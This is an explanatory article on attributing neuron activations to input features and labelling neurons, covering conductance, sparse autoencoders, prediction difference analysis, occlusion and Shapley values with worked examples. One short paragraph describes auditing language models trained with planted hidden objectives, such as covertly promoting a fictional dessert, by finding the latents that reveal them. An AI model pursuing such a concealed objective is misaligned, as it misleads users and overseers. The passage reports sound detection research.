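# Attributing neuron activations to input features and assigning neurons readable labels

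## What it means to attribute and label a neuron

An artificial neural network turns an input, such as a photograph or a sentence, into an output, such as a category or a guess at the next word. It does this through layers of arithmetic, each computing new numbers from those in the layer before. A neuron is a unit in a layer that computes one of these numbers, and the number it computes for a given input is its activation. Training adjusts the arithmetic until the outputs are good, but it does not specify what each neuron represents, so a researcher who reads an activation of 2.7 does not yet know what that number means.

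Attribution measures which parts of the input drove the neuron and how the neuron then affected the output. A label is a readable topic, concept name or sentence meant to describe the neuron. The two are easy to confuse, and a very small network helps to distinguish them.

### A network small enough to work by hand

Suppose a network scores film reviews and takes account of only three words, "dull", "slow" and "funny". Each word is an input feature, meaning a part of the input that someone can change separately from the rest. (In an image the input features might be pixels or patches, in a table the columns.) A feature has the value 1 if the word occurs in the review and 0 if it does not. The network has one layer of two neurons, A and B, and then an output:

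A = max(0, 3 × dull + 2 × slow − funny)

B = max(0, 4 × funny)

score = B − 2 × A

The multipliers are the weights, which training would normally set. The max(0, …) turns any negative total into zero. Neurons built this way are called ReLUs (rectified linear units). For the review "slow and dull, but funny", A's activation is 3 + 2 − 1 = 4 and B's is 4, so the score is 4 − 8 = −4, which means the review is unfavourable.

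### Three quantities

Take the word "funny" and neuron A. Without the word, A would have been 5; with it, A is 4. So the input attribution of "funny" for A is −1. (The subtraction, value with the feature minus value without it, is called a prediction difference.)

If we keep the words the same and set A to zero, which is called ablation, the score rises from −4 to +4, so A contributed −8 to the score. A's activation is positive, as it is for any active ReLU, so it doesn't show that the neuron lowers the score. For this reason, Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Yan (2018), in *How Important Is a Neuron?*, criticize the common practice of treating a large activation as a sign of importance.

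"Funny" also affects the review's score through A. The word lowered A by 1, and each unit of A lowers the score by 2 points, so this effect raised the score by 2 points. We have now computed three values for one word and one neuron, −1, −8 and +2, and all three are correct.

| Word | Effect on A | Effect on score through A | Effect on score through B | Whole effect on score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
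| dull | +3 | −6 | 0 | −6 |
| slow | +2 | −4 | 0 | −4 |
| funny | −1 | +2 | +4 | +6 |
| Sum | 4 | −8 | +4 | −4 |

The effects in A's column add up to A's contribution. The effects in a word's row, through A and B, add up to the word's total effect on the score. *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* (2022) generalizes these sums by splitting the network at a layer, so that F(x) = G(H(x)), where H computes the neurons from the input and G computes the output from the neurons. Each pair of an input feature and a neuron then has its own share of the output. Summing the shares over features gives a neuron's contribution, and summing them over neurons gives a feature's.

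The sums came out neatly partly because of the review. In "slow but funny", A is 1. Deleting "slow" takes A down to 0 and deleting "funny" takes it up to 2, so the two prediction differences are +1 and −1. They add up to nothing at all, though the activation is 1. Dhamdhere and colleagues avoid the problem by changing the input gradually instead of deleting a piece of it. Their measure, conductance, is the share of input feature i in the output F that passes through a neuron h:

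$$\mathrm{Cond}_i^h(x) = (x_i - x_i')\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F(x'+\alpha(x-x'))}{\partial h}\cdot\frac{\partial h}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

x is the input and x′ is a baseline that carries no information, in this case a review with none of the three words. As α goes from 0 to 1, the input moves in a straight line from the baseline to the real review. At each point, the formula multiplies how fast the neuron changes with the feature by how fast the output changes with the neuron, and the integral adds up the products. For "slow but funny", the conductances through A are −4 for "slow" and +2 for "funny", which sum to A's contribution of −2. The conductances of a whole layer always sum to F(x) − F(x′), a property called completeness. For the longer review, the formula gives the same numbers as the table.

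The terms for these quantities are inconsistent. Captum's *Algorithm Descriptions*, the documentation of a widely used software library, uses "neuron attribution" for the effect of inputs on a neuron and "layer attribution" for the effect of neurons on the output. Yet it lists the conductance of each input under neuron attribution, although conductance is a share of the output. *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition* (Melander, Alaoui and colleagues, 2026) uses terms from neuroscience. It calls a neuron's sensitivity to the input its receptive field and its effect on the output its projective field, and reserves "contribution" for the two combined. Readers told that a word "matters" to a neuron therefore have to check which of these the writer computed.

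### Why a label is a further step

The table describes only one review. If the review were just "funny", without the other two words, "funny" would have no effect on A, because A is zero with or without it. In their survey of work on language networks, *Neuron-level Interpretation of Deep NLP Models*, Sajjad, Durrani and Dalvi (2022) describe interpretations like the one in the table as local, meaning that they hold for a particular example and may not reflect the neuron's role over a large body of text.

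A label has to hold across many more inputs than an attribution does. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) describes the aim of most labels as a readable approximation of the function that maps any input to the neuron's activation. A good label therefore has to include the inputs that activate the neuron and exclude those that don't.

A label for neuron A can be checked against every possible input, because three words allow only eight different reviews. A is zero for the two that contain neither "dull" nor "slow", and between 1 and 5 for the other six. The label "complaints that a film is boring" fits all eight, but so do "the word dull or the word slow" and "unfavourable adjectives". A recipe for a slow cooker would distinguish the first two labels, but the eight reviews include no recipes. In real networks, nobody can list all the inputs, and the candidate labels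 are endless. Attributions reduce the number of plausible labels, but somebody still has to guess the concept and look for inputs on which the guess might fail. Sajjad and colleagues call this the main limitation of attribution methods, which identify the neurons that matter for a prediction but not what those neurons have learned.

### Which units to label

Large language models also have neurons like A and B, but more of them, in blocks called MLPs (multilayer perceptrons). Six layers of Meta's language model Llama-3.1-8B contain 86,016 neurons, according to *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (Shilov, Fel and colleagues, 2026). Convolutional image networks apply the same small set of weights at every position of a picture, so each pattern produces a grid of activations. This grid is called a channel, and researchers usually treat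 it as a single unit by averaging over the positions.

A neuron is often hard to label because it responds to several unrelated things. Such neurons are called polysemantic. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023) describes one in a small language model that was active on academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. One possible cause of polysemanticity is superposition, in which a network that has more things to represent than neurons gives each thing its own combination of neurons. This works as long as few of those things are present at once.

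If that is right, the thing to label is the combination. Bricken and colleagues looked for combinations with a sparse autoencoder, an auxiliary network that learns to rebuild a layer's activations from a larger set of units while keeping most of those units at zero. These units are latents. Each latent has a direction d, a fixed pattern across the neurons, and a strength f on the input at hand. The layer's activations x are then approximately a constant plus the sum of the active patterns:

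x ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …

The team turned a layer of 512 neurons into 4,096 latents and found the latents much easier to interpret. (Most papers call latents "features", which is confusing because inputs have features too.) The sparse autoencoders in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) have a total of 425,984 latents for a language model with 26 layers.

Latents, however, reproduce the layer only approximately, and the part they miss has no interpretation. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue that earlier comparisons were unfair to neurons because they used the MLP block's outputs, where the neurons are already mixed together, instead of the activations inside it. With the activations and a better attribution method, about 200 neurons of Llama-3.1-8B were enough to reproduce almost perfectly the model's choice between singular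 and plural verbs, which is as compact as a circuit of latents. This is only one grammatical task, so it hardly settles whether neurons or latents are the better unit, but it does mean that neurons are still worth labelling.

A unit may also be a group of neurons. Shilov and colleagues searched ten million pieces of text for neurons that repeatedly matter together, and found six, each in a different layer, that promote words beginning with a vowel after "an". Zeroing all six changed the probability of the model's most likely next word by 0.42 on average, from an initial average of 0.57. Zeroing any one of them did almost nothing, so measuring contributions one neuron at a time would have missed all six.

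### What a unit responds to and what it promotes

The label for those six neurons describes their effect on the output, whereas "complaints that a film is boring" describes what activates neuron A. A label for A's effect on the output would be something like "lowers the score". Both kinds of label can be true of the same neuron, but neither implies the other.

*Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan et al., 2025) describes a unit that is active mainly on sentences about business and competition, but that moves the model's output towards war when amplified. The unit seems to promote "war" in social and commercial settings, as in "trade war" or "bidding war". A label based only on the unit's inputs or only on its effect on the output would have missed this.

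Neuronpedia, a public catalogue of latents, shows evidence about both the text that activates a latent and the latent's effect on the model's output. For one latent of the language model GPT-2, it lists the words whose scores the latent raises most, starting with "biblical", "Gospel" and "Scripture". A latent of another model, Gemma-2B, has the label "Biblical passages and religious verses". A language model wrote this label based on text and the latent's activations on it.

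Gur-Arieh and colleagues measured how much the choice of evidence matters with two tests, one of what activates a unit and one of how the unit affects the model's output. In the input test, a language model reads the label and writes five sentences that should activate the unit and five that should not. The label passes if the first five activate the unit more on average. For neurons of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, labels based on strongly activating text passed 85.6% of the time, and labels based on promoted words 71.2%. In the output test, the researchers amplify the unit while the model writes, and a judge given the label must pick the resulting text over two decoys. Labels based on promoted words did better on this test. For one set of latents in Gemma-2, they passed 56.5% of the time and labels based on activating text 49.2%, where guessing would pass about a third of the time. Labels that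 drew on both kinds of evidence generally did best on both tests. Most labels in circulation describe only what activates a unit, which is a reason for caution when using one to steer a model.

### What labels are for

Neuron labels can help find the cause of a model's errors. Choi, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description*, released labels for every neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and a tool for browsing them. A reader commenting on *Introducing Transluce*, the founding letter of the organisation behind the labels, asked the model how many r's are in "berry", and it answered zero. The active neurons included a cluster about currency and Indian cities, apparently because "Rs" abbreviates rupees. With those neurons suppressed, the model answered two.

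A unit can be active when a model makes an error without causing that error. In *From Error Prediction to Causal Influence*, Nourbakhsh, Danilov and colleagues (2026) looked for latents that predict wrong answers to multiple-choice questions, and found them in both of the models they studied. Changing those latents shifted the models' preferences among the answers more than changing random ones did, but rarely turned a wrong answer into a right one.

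Labels can also help researchers decide which units to delete from a network. In *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features* (2022), researchers at MIT, Northeastern University and Allegheny College trained an image classifier on pictures, half of which had the correct answer written in a corner, then tested it on pictures with a random answer written there. According to their automatic labels, 300 of the 1,024 units responded to text. Deleting 13 of these raised accuracy on the misleading pictures by 4.9 percentage points (3.1 if the researchers did not use such pictures to decide how many units to delete). Deleting units by the same ranking but ignoring their labels raised accuracy by less than 1 point.

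The same team used labels for auditing, which means checking a model for something its makers would not want in it. They compared image classifiers trained on ordinary photographs with classifiers trained on photographs with all faces blurred to protect privacy. Using the labels, they found 213 face-selective neurons in the ordinary models and 142 in the models trained on blurred faces, so blurring evidently did not prevent such neurons from forming.

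Researchers can run a sharper check on language models because they can plant what they then look for. In *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models* (2026), the planted objectives included promoting a fictional dessert called Lunaria Mousse. Some of the latents that best separated transcripts showing an objective from ordinary ones were most active on text that named the dessert. Ranking latents this way requires transcripts that already show the objective, which a real auditor may not have.

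### The order of the work

To label a unit, researchers attribute its activation on particular inputs to features of those inputs and measure what the unit contributes to the output. They then write a label that accounts for both and test it on inputs that weren't used to write it.

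## Measuring the effect of removing part of an input

Deleting a word from a film review was easy because the network used 0 to mean that the word was absent. Most inputs have no such value. A pixel value of 0 can mean black, and a 0 in the age column of a hospital's table means a newborn. To measure how a pixel or column affects a neuron, a researcher first has to decide what to replace it with.

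Marko Robnik-Šikonja and Igor Kononenko, two Slovenian computer scientists, proposed a general way of doing this in *Explaining Classifications for Individual Instances* (2008). It now goes by the name of prediction difference analysis. They designed it for classifiers, which give each possible category a probability, but it needs only a classifier's inputs and outputs, so it works on anything that turns inputs into numbers, including a neuron. The score of feature i is the prediction difference introduced earlier,

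f(x) − f(x∖i)

where f(x) is the output for the input x and f(x∖i) is the output when feature i is unknown. The difficulty is all in the second term.

### Three ways to make a feature unknown

Some classifiers accept "unknown" as a feature's value. Gu and Tresp (2019), in *Contextual Prediction Difference Analysis for Explaining Individual Image Classifications*, give the example of naive Bayes, which multiplies one factor for each feature and can leave a factor out. Most neural networks can't do this. An image network, for example, needs a number for every pixel.

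Another way to measure a feature's effect is to retrain the classifier without it. For a photograph of 224 × 224 pixels, testing every pixel this way would take 50,176 rounds of training. Retraining also measures how useful the feature is for the task rather than how the original classifier used it, because the new classifier may learn to rely on other features. It can't measure a feature's effect on a particular neuron, because the new network may have no neuron that corresponds to the original one.

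The remaining way is to leave the classifier alone and average over replacement values. The researcher puts each possible value v in the feature's place, runs the classifier, and weights each result by how likely that value is:

$$p(c\mid x_{\setminus i})=\sum_{v}p(x_i=v\mid x_{\setminus i})\;p(c\mid x_{\setminus i},\,x_i=v)$$

Here c is the category of interest. The first factor, the probability of v given the rest of the input, is hard to estimate when there are many features. Robnik-Šikonja and Kononenko replaced it with p(v), the share of the whole dataset in which the feature has the value v. This approach, called marginal sampling, treats the feature as independent of all the others. *Explanation of Prediction Models with ExplainPrediction* describes a package for the R programming language that still offers the method in this form, under the name EXPLAIN.

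### Probability, information and weight of evidence

There are also several ways to compare the two outputs. One can subtract the probabilities. One can subtract their logarithms, log₂ p(c|x) − log₂ p(c|x∖i), which measures in bits how much less surprising the category is once the feature is known. Or one can convert the probabilities into odds, p / (1 − p), and subtract the logarithms of those. Robnik-Šikonja and Kononenko call this last quantity the weight of evidence:

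WE = log₂ odds(c|x) − log₂ odds(c|x∖i)

The choice matters more than it may seem to. In each row below, the feature adds 0.09 to the probability:

| With the feature | Without it | Probability difference | Information (bits) | Weight of evidence (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.09 | 0.14 | 3.46 |
| 0.50 | 0.41 | 0.09 | 0.29 | 0.53 |
| 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 3.32 | 3.46 |

Raising a probability from 90% to 99% cuts the chance of error to a tenth, but it barely changes the information measure. Weight of evidence treats probabilities near 0 and near 1 symmetrically. It becomes infinite if either probability is exactly 0 or 1, so the method first keeps each probability between those values with the Laplace correction, p ← (pN + 1) / (N + K), where N is the number of training examples and K is the number of categories.

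### A worked example

A rule about four features, A1 to A4, each of which is 0 or 1, shows how the method works:

C = A1 AND (A2 = A3)

C is true when A1 is 1 and A2 equals A3, regardless of A4. Suppose a classifier has learned this rule perfectly from the 16 possible inputs. For the input x = (1, 0, 0, 1), it gives C a probability of 1 because A1 is 1 and A2 and A3 are both 0.

We now remove A1 by replacing it with its value in each of the 16 inputs and averaging the results. Half of the inputs have A1 = 0, which makes C false, and the other half have A1 = 1, which leaves C true. The probability of C therefore falls from 1 to 0.5, so the probability difference is 0.5 and the information is 1 bit. The weight of evidence needs the correction, with N = 16 and K = 2, which changes the probability of 1 to 17/18 (odds of 17 to 1) and leaves the probability of 0.5 at 9/18 (even odds). The weight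 of evidence is therefore log₂ 17 − log₂ 1 = 4.09 bits.

Removing A2 gives the same result, since A2 = 1 would break the match with A3, and so does removing A3. Removing A4 changes nothing, so it scores 0 on every scale. (A feature that the classifier does use can also score 0, if the other features are enough for the same output without it.)

As with the film reviews, the prediction differences don't add up to the whole effect. They sum to 1.5, but knowing all four features raised the probability of C by only 0.75, since C is true for a quarter of all inputs. The figure of 4.09 bits depends heavily on the correction. If the classifier had learned the same rule from 1,000 examples, the corrected odds would have been 1,001 to 1 and A1 would have scored 9.97 bits. So when a classifier is almost certain, a weight of evidence is good for ranking the features of one input but not for comparing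 classifiers.

### From table columns to photographs

The 2008 method removes one feature at a time and treats it as independent of the rest. Neither choice suits photographs, because a single pixel rarely matters much and its neighbours largely determine its colour. Zintgraf, Cohen and colleagues (2017) adapted the method to image networks in *Visualizing Deep Neural Network Decisions*, changing how it selects replacement values, how much it removes at once, and which outputs it can explain.

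The researchers chose replacement values by conditional sampling, which draws values that are plausible given the pixels around the gap. Marginal sampling instead fills the gap with pixels from the same place in other pictures, so part of a red jacket might replace a patch of clear blue sky. The network may well react to the jacket, and the score then measures something other than the loss of the sky. To keep conditional sampling manageable, the researchers assumed that a pixel depends mainly on a small neighbourhood and that this dependence is the same everywhere in a picture, so one statistical model serves for every position. The second assumption is reasonable for ordinary photographs but less so for brain scans, which technicians align so that a given position always shows the same part of the brain. When the researchers analysed such scans, giving the model the position made the explanations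 slightly easier to interpret.

With conditional sampling, a part of the picture scores highly only if it affects the output and is hard to predict from its surroundings. In a picture of a saxophone, marginal sampling gave high scores to pixels that were easy to predict from their neighbours, while conditional sampling concentrated the scores around the saxophone. Maps from conditional sampling look better, but they can give low scores to pixels that the network relies on because those pixels are predictable.

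The team also removed square patches instead of single pixels, expecting that losing one pixel in 50,000 would barely affect a network. Removing single pixels did have a measurable effect, but the mix of positive and negative scores was hard to interpret.

### The patch algorithm

With the team's usual settings, the procedure for one picture and one category is as follows.

1. Choose a patch of 10 × 10 pixels to remove, and mark out a patch of 14 × 14 pixels that contains it.
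2. Use the 96 pixels in the border between the two to draw 10 plausible fillings for the inner patch.
3. Run the network on the picture with each filling, and average the 10 probabilities it gives the category.
4. Compute the weight of evidence from the original probability and this average, and add it to the running total of each of the 100 pixels in the inner patch.
5. Move the patch along by one pixel and repeat until it has been everywhere. Then divide each pixel's total by the number of patches that included it.

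The fillings come from a multivariate normal distribution, a bell curve in many dimensions, which describes how the colour values in a patch vary together. *A New Method to Visualize Deep Neural Networks* (Zintgraf, Cohen and Welling, 2016), an earlier version of the work, estimated this distribution from about 25,000 patches of other photographs. The distribution is a crude model of photographs, and the team expected better generative models to improve the results.

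Suppose the network gives "ostrich" a probability of 0.9, and the average probability is 0.6 when a 100-pixel patch containing the bird's beak is filled in ten different ways. The odds fall from 9 to 1.5, so the weight of evidence is log₂ 6, or 2.58 bits. Every pixel in the patch receives this value, including any that show only background.

The last step partly corrects this. Suppose a picture is a single row of five pixels and a patch is two pixels wide, so the patch has four positions, which score 0, 3, 1 and 0. The first pixel was only in the first patch, so it gets 0. The second was in the first two patches, so it gets their average, (0 + 3) / 2 = 1.5. The others get 2, 0.5 and 0. The map now peaks at the third pixel, which was in both patches with nonzero scores. But averaging makes the peak lower than the highest patch score and spreads it to the pixels beside it, which is why large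 patches make blurred maps. In a real picture, most pixels belong to 100 patches, while a corner pixel belongs to only one, so the scores along the edges are less reliable.

### From the output to a hidden neuron

None of this requires the output to be a category. To find out what drives a hidden neuron, one runs the network as far as that neuron and records its activation z instead of a probability. Activations have no odds, so Zintgraf and colleagues simply subtract. They call the result the activation difference:

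$$\mathrm{AD}_i(z\mid x)=z(x)-\mathbb{E}\left[z(x_{\setminus i},\,v)\right]$$

The second term is the neuron's average activation over the replacement values v. This is an input attribution as defined earlier, with an average in place of a deletion. (The same formula works if x is a hidden layer, in which case it gives the effect of one neuron on another.)

When the effect of removing a word is averaged over possible replacements, the result depends on the probability assigned to each replacement. In the film-review network, neuron A had an activation of 4 for "slow and dull, but funny" and 5 with "funny" deleted, so deletion gave the word an attribution of −1. Suppose 30% of all reviews contain "funny". Marginal sampling then puts the word back 30% of the time, so the average activation is 0.3 × 4 + 0.7 × 5 = 4.7 and the activation difference is −0.7. Conditional sampling instead uses the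 share of reviews calling a film both slow and dull that also call it funny. The difference is −0.9 if that share is 10% and −0.1 if it is 90%.

In a convolutional network, each channel has one unit for every position in its grid. Zintgraf and colleagues made a map for each unit, showing which pixels raised or lowered its activation, and then averaged the maps over all the units in the channel. The common practice of treating a channel as a single unit, here by averaging its activations before making one map, gives the same result because the activation difference involves only subtraction and averaging. Both methods miss a patch that raises one unit and lowers its neighbour by the same amount, since the two effects cancel.

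### What the maps showed

The team applied this to GoogLeNet, an image classifier from Google. In the first layer, the channels responded to simple patterns such as edges. In a layer near the middle, several responded to the facial features of a cat. In the last convolutional layer, few channels were active for any one picture, so the researchers inferred that the units there were highly specialised.

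They then looked at the maps of a few middle-layer channels for several pictures. One channel responded mostly to the eyes of animals, and another mostly to the background. This is labelling by eye, in which a person compares the maps, notices what the red areas have in common and names it.

The team interpreted the maps for whole categories in a similar way. When GoogLeNet recognised a cockatoo, the bird's face counted for the decision and parts of its body against it. The team thought this was probably because the white body was evidence for the network's second choice, a white wolf. In a picture of a hot-air balloon, another network, VGG, relied heavily on the basket. Its second choice was a parachute, so perhaps it had learned that a square basket tells the two apart. Both explanations are plausible, but nobody tested them, for example by swapping the basket for a person.

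The evidence for the eye channel is thin. The researchers chose the pictures in the main text from a small set to show a range of behaviour, and described them as quite representative. An appendix has maps for 34 randomly chosen pictures, but only for the categories, not for hidden channels. They did not measure how often the channel responds to eyes or what else activates it. It might respond just as strongly to buttons or car wheels, which a handful of animal pictures would not reveal.

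Gu and Tresp later tested the method quantitatively, although again only for categories. For each of 1,000 photographs, they found the point that each method scored highest, covered it with a 9 × 9 patch of a constant colour, and measured how far the odds of the category fell. Prediction difference analysis did worse than their own variant of it. The test is narrow because it examines only one point on each map and removes it by painting over it, which conditional sampling was meant to avoid. Still, the result is a reason not to judge these maps by how sensible they look.

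### What it costs

In 2017, analyzing one picture on a graphics processor took the team 20 minutes with the network AlexNet, 30 with GoogLeNet and 70 with VGG. Zhou and Kainz (2018), in *Efficient Image Evidence Analysis of CNN Classification Results*, calculated that about 50,000 patch positions with 10 fillings each require some 500,000 runs of the network. Drawing the fillings took about 5 minutes on their equipment, and running VGG on them would have taken 172 minutes.

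Each run produces the activations of every neuron in the network, so the same 500,000 runs can be used to study thousands of neurons. For neurons in an early layer, the runs can also stop at that layer, which saves computation. Each additional picture still needs its own runs, however, and labeling a neuron requires many pictures.

Besides faster processors, several changes to the method have since made this analysis faster. The simplest is to move the patch five pixels at a time, which reduces the number of positions by a factor of 25. Gu and Tresp found that steps of up to five pixels made no important difference to the map in their own variant. Zhou and Kainz replaced the 10 fillings with one, the average filling given the surroundings, which made the analysis about 10 times faster. Together, these two changes reduce the number of runs to about 1,850, which would take less than a minute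 at the speed Zhou and Kainz measured for VGG.

Using the average filling is faster than averaging a neuron's activations over many fillings, but it can give the wrong result for a ReLU. Suppose half of the fillings would give a neuron a total input of +2 and the other half −2. Its activations are then 2 and 0, with an average of 1, but the average filling gives a total input of 0 and an activation of 0. The error is small when the fillings have similar effects, as they usually do for a small patch. Zhou and Kainz compared the two calculations on 200 pictures, using 500 fillings for each, and the difference in AlexNet's output was close to zero for more than half of the pictures.

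*Adaptive occlusion sensitivity analysis for visually explaining video recognition networks* (2022) goes further and avoids most of the runs. It uses the gradient, which gives the slope of the output with respect to every pixel, to estimate what each filling would do:

f(x′) ≈ f(x) + Σⱼ (x′ⱼ − xⱼ) × ∂f/∂xⱼ

Here x′ is the input with the filling added, and the sum runs over its pixels. The same gradient is used for every patch, so conditional sampling takes almost the same amount of computation as covering the patch with a fixed colour. However, the estimate assumes that the gradient stays constant from x to x′. An inactive ReLU has a gradient of zero, so the formula would miss the effect of any filling that switches it on.

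Occlusion can also be made faster without approximation. A small patch leaves most of the picture unchanged, so most of the arithmetic in the early layers of a convolutional network gives the same results each time. Nakandala, Kumar and Papakonstantinou (2019), in *Incremental and Approximate Inference for Faster Occlusion-based Deep CNN Explanations*, stored the results for the original picture and recomputed only what the patch could affect. This was up to 5 times faster with identical results, and up to 35 times faster if the user accepted a slightly less accurate map.

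### Inputs that can simply be shorter

With newer networks, researchers can again, to some extent, mark a feature as unknown. A vision transformer cuts a picture into squares and turns each into a token, which is a list of numbers. It can process any number of tokens, so a researcher can remove one without replacing it. Kang, Anzaku and colleagues (2025), in *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers*, removed each of a picture's 196 tokens in turn and recorded how much the probability of the correct category fell. This takes 196 extra runs instead of half a million and avoids the debatable choice of what to put in the removed token's place.

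Kang and colleagues used the scores to look for pictures that a network recognises for the wrong reasons. They divided the average score of the tokens outside the box drawn around the object by the average score of those inside. A ratio above 1 means that the surroundings mattered more than the object, and the causes they found included watermarks. The method could work just as well for hidden neurons. However, its maps are coarse, with one score for each square of 16 × 16 pixels, and a network that has only seen complete pictures may react to the fact that a token is missing, whatever that token showed. Kang and colleagues rely on earlier findings that this reaction is weaker than the reaction to a painted-over patch.

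Text can also be shorter. Liu, Kandpal and Raffel (2024), in *AttriBoT*, studied which parts of a document a language model used in answering a question. They delete a sentence or paragraph and measure the change in the log-probability of the model's original answer. (This is the information scale, and a sensible choice here, since any particular long answer has a minute probability and the difference between p and p / (1 − p) vanishes.) For a model with 70 billion parameters and a long document, even one run per sentence is expensive, so they combined several economies:

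- The model processes text from left to right, so everything before the deleted sentence comes out as it did before. Storing those results saves about half the work.
- Deleting whole paragraphs first shows where to look. With ten paragraphs, one might keep the two that matter most and test only their sentences.
- A smaller model from the same family can stand in for the large one, because the two mostly agree about which passages matter.

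Together, these techniques made the analysis more than 300 times faster in some cases, but only some of them carry over to neurons. Stored results are as useful for measuring an activation as for measuring an answer, but a smaller model can't be substituted because it has no neuron that corresponds to the one under study. Searching by paragraph works if a paragraph's effect is close to the sum of its sentences' effects. Liu and colleagues found a correlation of 0.97 between the two for answers. This may not hold for a single ReLU neuron, because its activation may not fall until the last relevant word is removed.

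The most recent speedups come from predicting the scores instead of measuring them. *Real-Time Visual Attribution Streaming in Thinking Model* (2026) describes a small estimator that scores the regions of a picture for each word a model generates. It was 71 times faster than removing the regions one at a time, and came within 3% of that method on one measure of quality and 2% on another. However, a learned estimator needs training examples, and its scores are only estimates of the effect of removing each region.

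Without such measures, removal is slow. *Beyond Occlusion* (2025) reports that covering regions of a microscope slide one by one, to explain a network that detects prostate cancer, takes between 30 and 90 minutes per slide. According to *Bridging Human and Model Attention* (2026), covering a picture pixel by pixel can take several hours, and people commonly use patches of 5 × 5 or 10 × 10 pixels instead. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond* (2020) compared three methods and found covering regions the slowest, but the easiest to implement and usable on any network, even one that runs on another company's servers and returns only its outputs.

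### Choices for the user

Patch size has the most visible effect. Zintgraf and colleagues tried several sizes and chose 10 × 10 for photographs of everyday objects, as a compromise between single pixels, which gave confusing signs, and large patches, which blurred the map. For brain scans they used cubes three units wide. Gu and Tresp preferred 20 × 20 for their variant and noted that the best size depends on the size of the object. Maps made with different patch sizes differ in more than sharpness. A network's output may change little when any one pixel of an eye is removed, yet change a lot when the whole eye is removed, so it is worth making the map at two or three sizes before naming what a neuron responds to.

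The number of fillings matters less, at least with conditional sampling. Zintgraf and colleagues used 20 in 2016 and 10 in 2017, and saw no significant difference with more. The right number depends on how much the fillings' effects vary. If a neuron's activation has a standard deviation of about 1 across fillings, the average of 10 is uncertain by about 0.3, so a patch that scores 0.2 may not matter at all. With 100 fillings, the uncertainty falls to 0.1. Marginal sampling, which pastes in pieces of unrelated pictures, usually produces more variation, so it needs more fillings.

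When the output is a category, the user also has to choose whether to measure the effect before or after the softmax. The softmax, the last step of most classifiers, turns the categories' raw scores into probabilities that sum to 1, so a category can become less probable either because its own score fell or because another one rose. If a network gives "African elephant" a raw score of 5 and "Indian elephant" a score of 4, with all other categories far behind, the probability of "African elephant" is 73%. If removing the trunk lowers both scores by 2, the probability is still 73%. The trunk's measured contribution to "African elephant" is therefore 2 before the softmax and 0 after it.

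Zintgraf and colleagues compared maps computed before and after the softmax for a photograph of an elephant. Before the softmax, the maps for the three most probable kinds of elephant looked much alike. After it, they differed mainly at the ears, which the network used to tell the kinds apart. Raw scores are therefore better for finding what the network recognizes as an elephant, and probabilities for finding why it chose one kind over the others. With raw scores, there is also no need to choose between probability, information and weight of evidence, because the effect of removing part of the input is simply the change in the score.

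For a hidden ReLU neuron, the effect can similarly be measured on the total before or after negative values become zero. In the review that contains only "funny", removing the word raises neuron A's total from −1 to 0 but leaves its activation at 0. The word therefore lowers the neuron's total, but in this review that has no effect on later parts of the network. A label meant to describe the neuron's activation should be based on the activation, but the totals are useful for finding inputs that suppress a neuron, because removing such inputs can leave the activation at 0.

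## When removing inputs misleads, and the alternatives

Removing one feature at a time shows whether the activation would change if that feature alone were unknown. For some inputs, removing any single feature leaves the activation unchanged, even though the features together completely determine it. In other cases, the activation changes only because the altered input is unusual. Researchers have proposed remedies for both problems, but each has a drawback, usually more computing time or a new choice that the user has to justify.

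### Features that can stand in for each other

Removing one feature at a time gave sensible scores for the rule C = A1 AND (A2 = A3) on the input (1, 0, 0, 1). On the input (0, 0, 1, 0), C is false for two reasons: A1 is 0, and A2 differs from A3. Changing any one feature fixes at most one of these, so C stays false and removal scores all four features 0. But the features did matter, because C is true for a quarter of all inputs and false for this one.

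Štrumbelj and Kononenko (2010), in *An Efficient Explanation of Individual Classifications using Game Theory*, give a simpler example, "1 OR 1". The result is still 1 if someone hides the first value, and still 1 if someone hides the second instead, so neither seems to matter. Their remedy is the Shapley value, which game theorists use to share out a team's earnings among its members. Imagine that every feature starts out unknown and someone reveals them one by one, noting how much each changes the average output. The changes depend on the order, so the Shapley value of a feature is its average change over all possible orders:

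$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\bigr]$$

N is the set of all n features, and v(S) is the average output when the features in S keep their values and the others vary. The fraction is the share of orderings of the features in which exactly those in S come before feature i.

For the input (0, 0, 1, 0), the probability of C starts at 1/4 and ends at 0. A4 never changes it, so the six orders of the other three features are enough:

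| Order | Change from A1 | Change from A2 | Change from A3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1, A2, A3 | −1/4 | 0 | 0 |
| A1, A3, A2 | −1/4 | 0 | 0 |
| A2, A1, A3 | −1/4 | 0 | 0 |
| A3, A1, A2 | −1/4 | 0 | 0 |
| A2, A3, A1 | 0 | 0 | −1/4 |
| A3, A2, A1 | 0 | −1/4 | 0 |
| Average | −1/6 | −1/24 | −1/24 |

A1 determines the outcome on its own unless A2 and A3 both come before it. A2 and A3 determine it only as a pair, so they get less credit. The averages add up to −1/4, the full fall in probability. In "1 OR 1", each value gets 1/8, which together account for the rise from 3/4 to 1.

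The problem is that the number of subsets doubles with each extra feature. Twenty features have about a million subsets, and the 196 tokens of the vision transformer described earlier have about 10⁵⁹. Štrumbelj and Kononenko therefore estimate the values by sampling. For each sample, they draw a random order of the features and a random second input. They build one mixture that keeps the original values for every feature up to and including i in that order and takes the rest from the second input. They build another that is the same except that feature i also comes from the second input, and subtract the classifier's output for this mixture from its output for the first mixture.

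They calculate that, in the worst case, bringing 99% of the estimates within 0.01 of the true value takes about 65,000 samples per feature. Each sample requires running the classifier twice, so that is about 130,000 runs per feature. In their tests, only about 1,000 samples per feature gave reasonable estimates, and most explanations took less than a minute on a laptop, although one classifier with 279 features took more than an hour.

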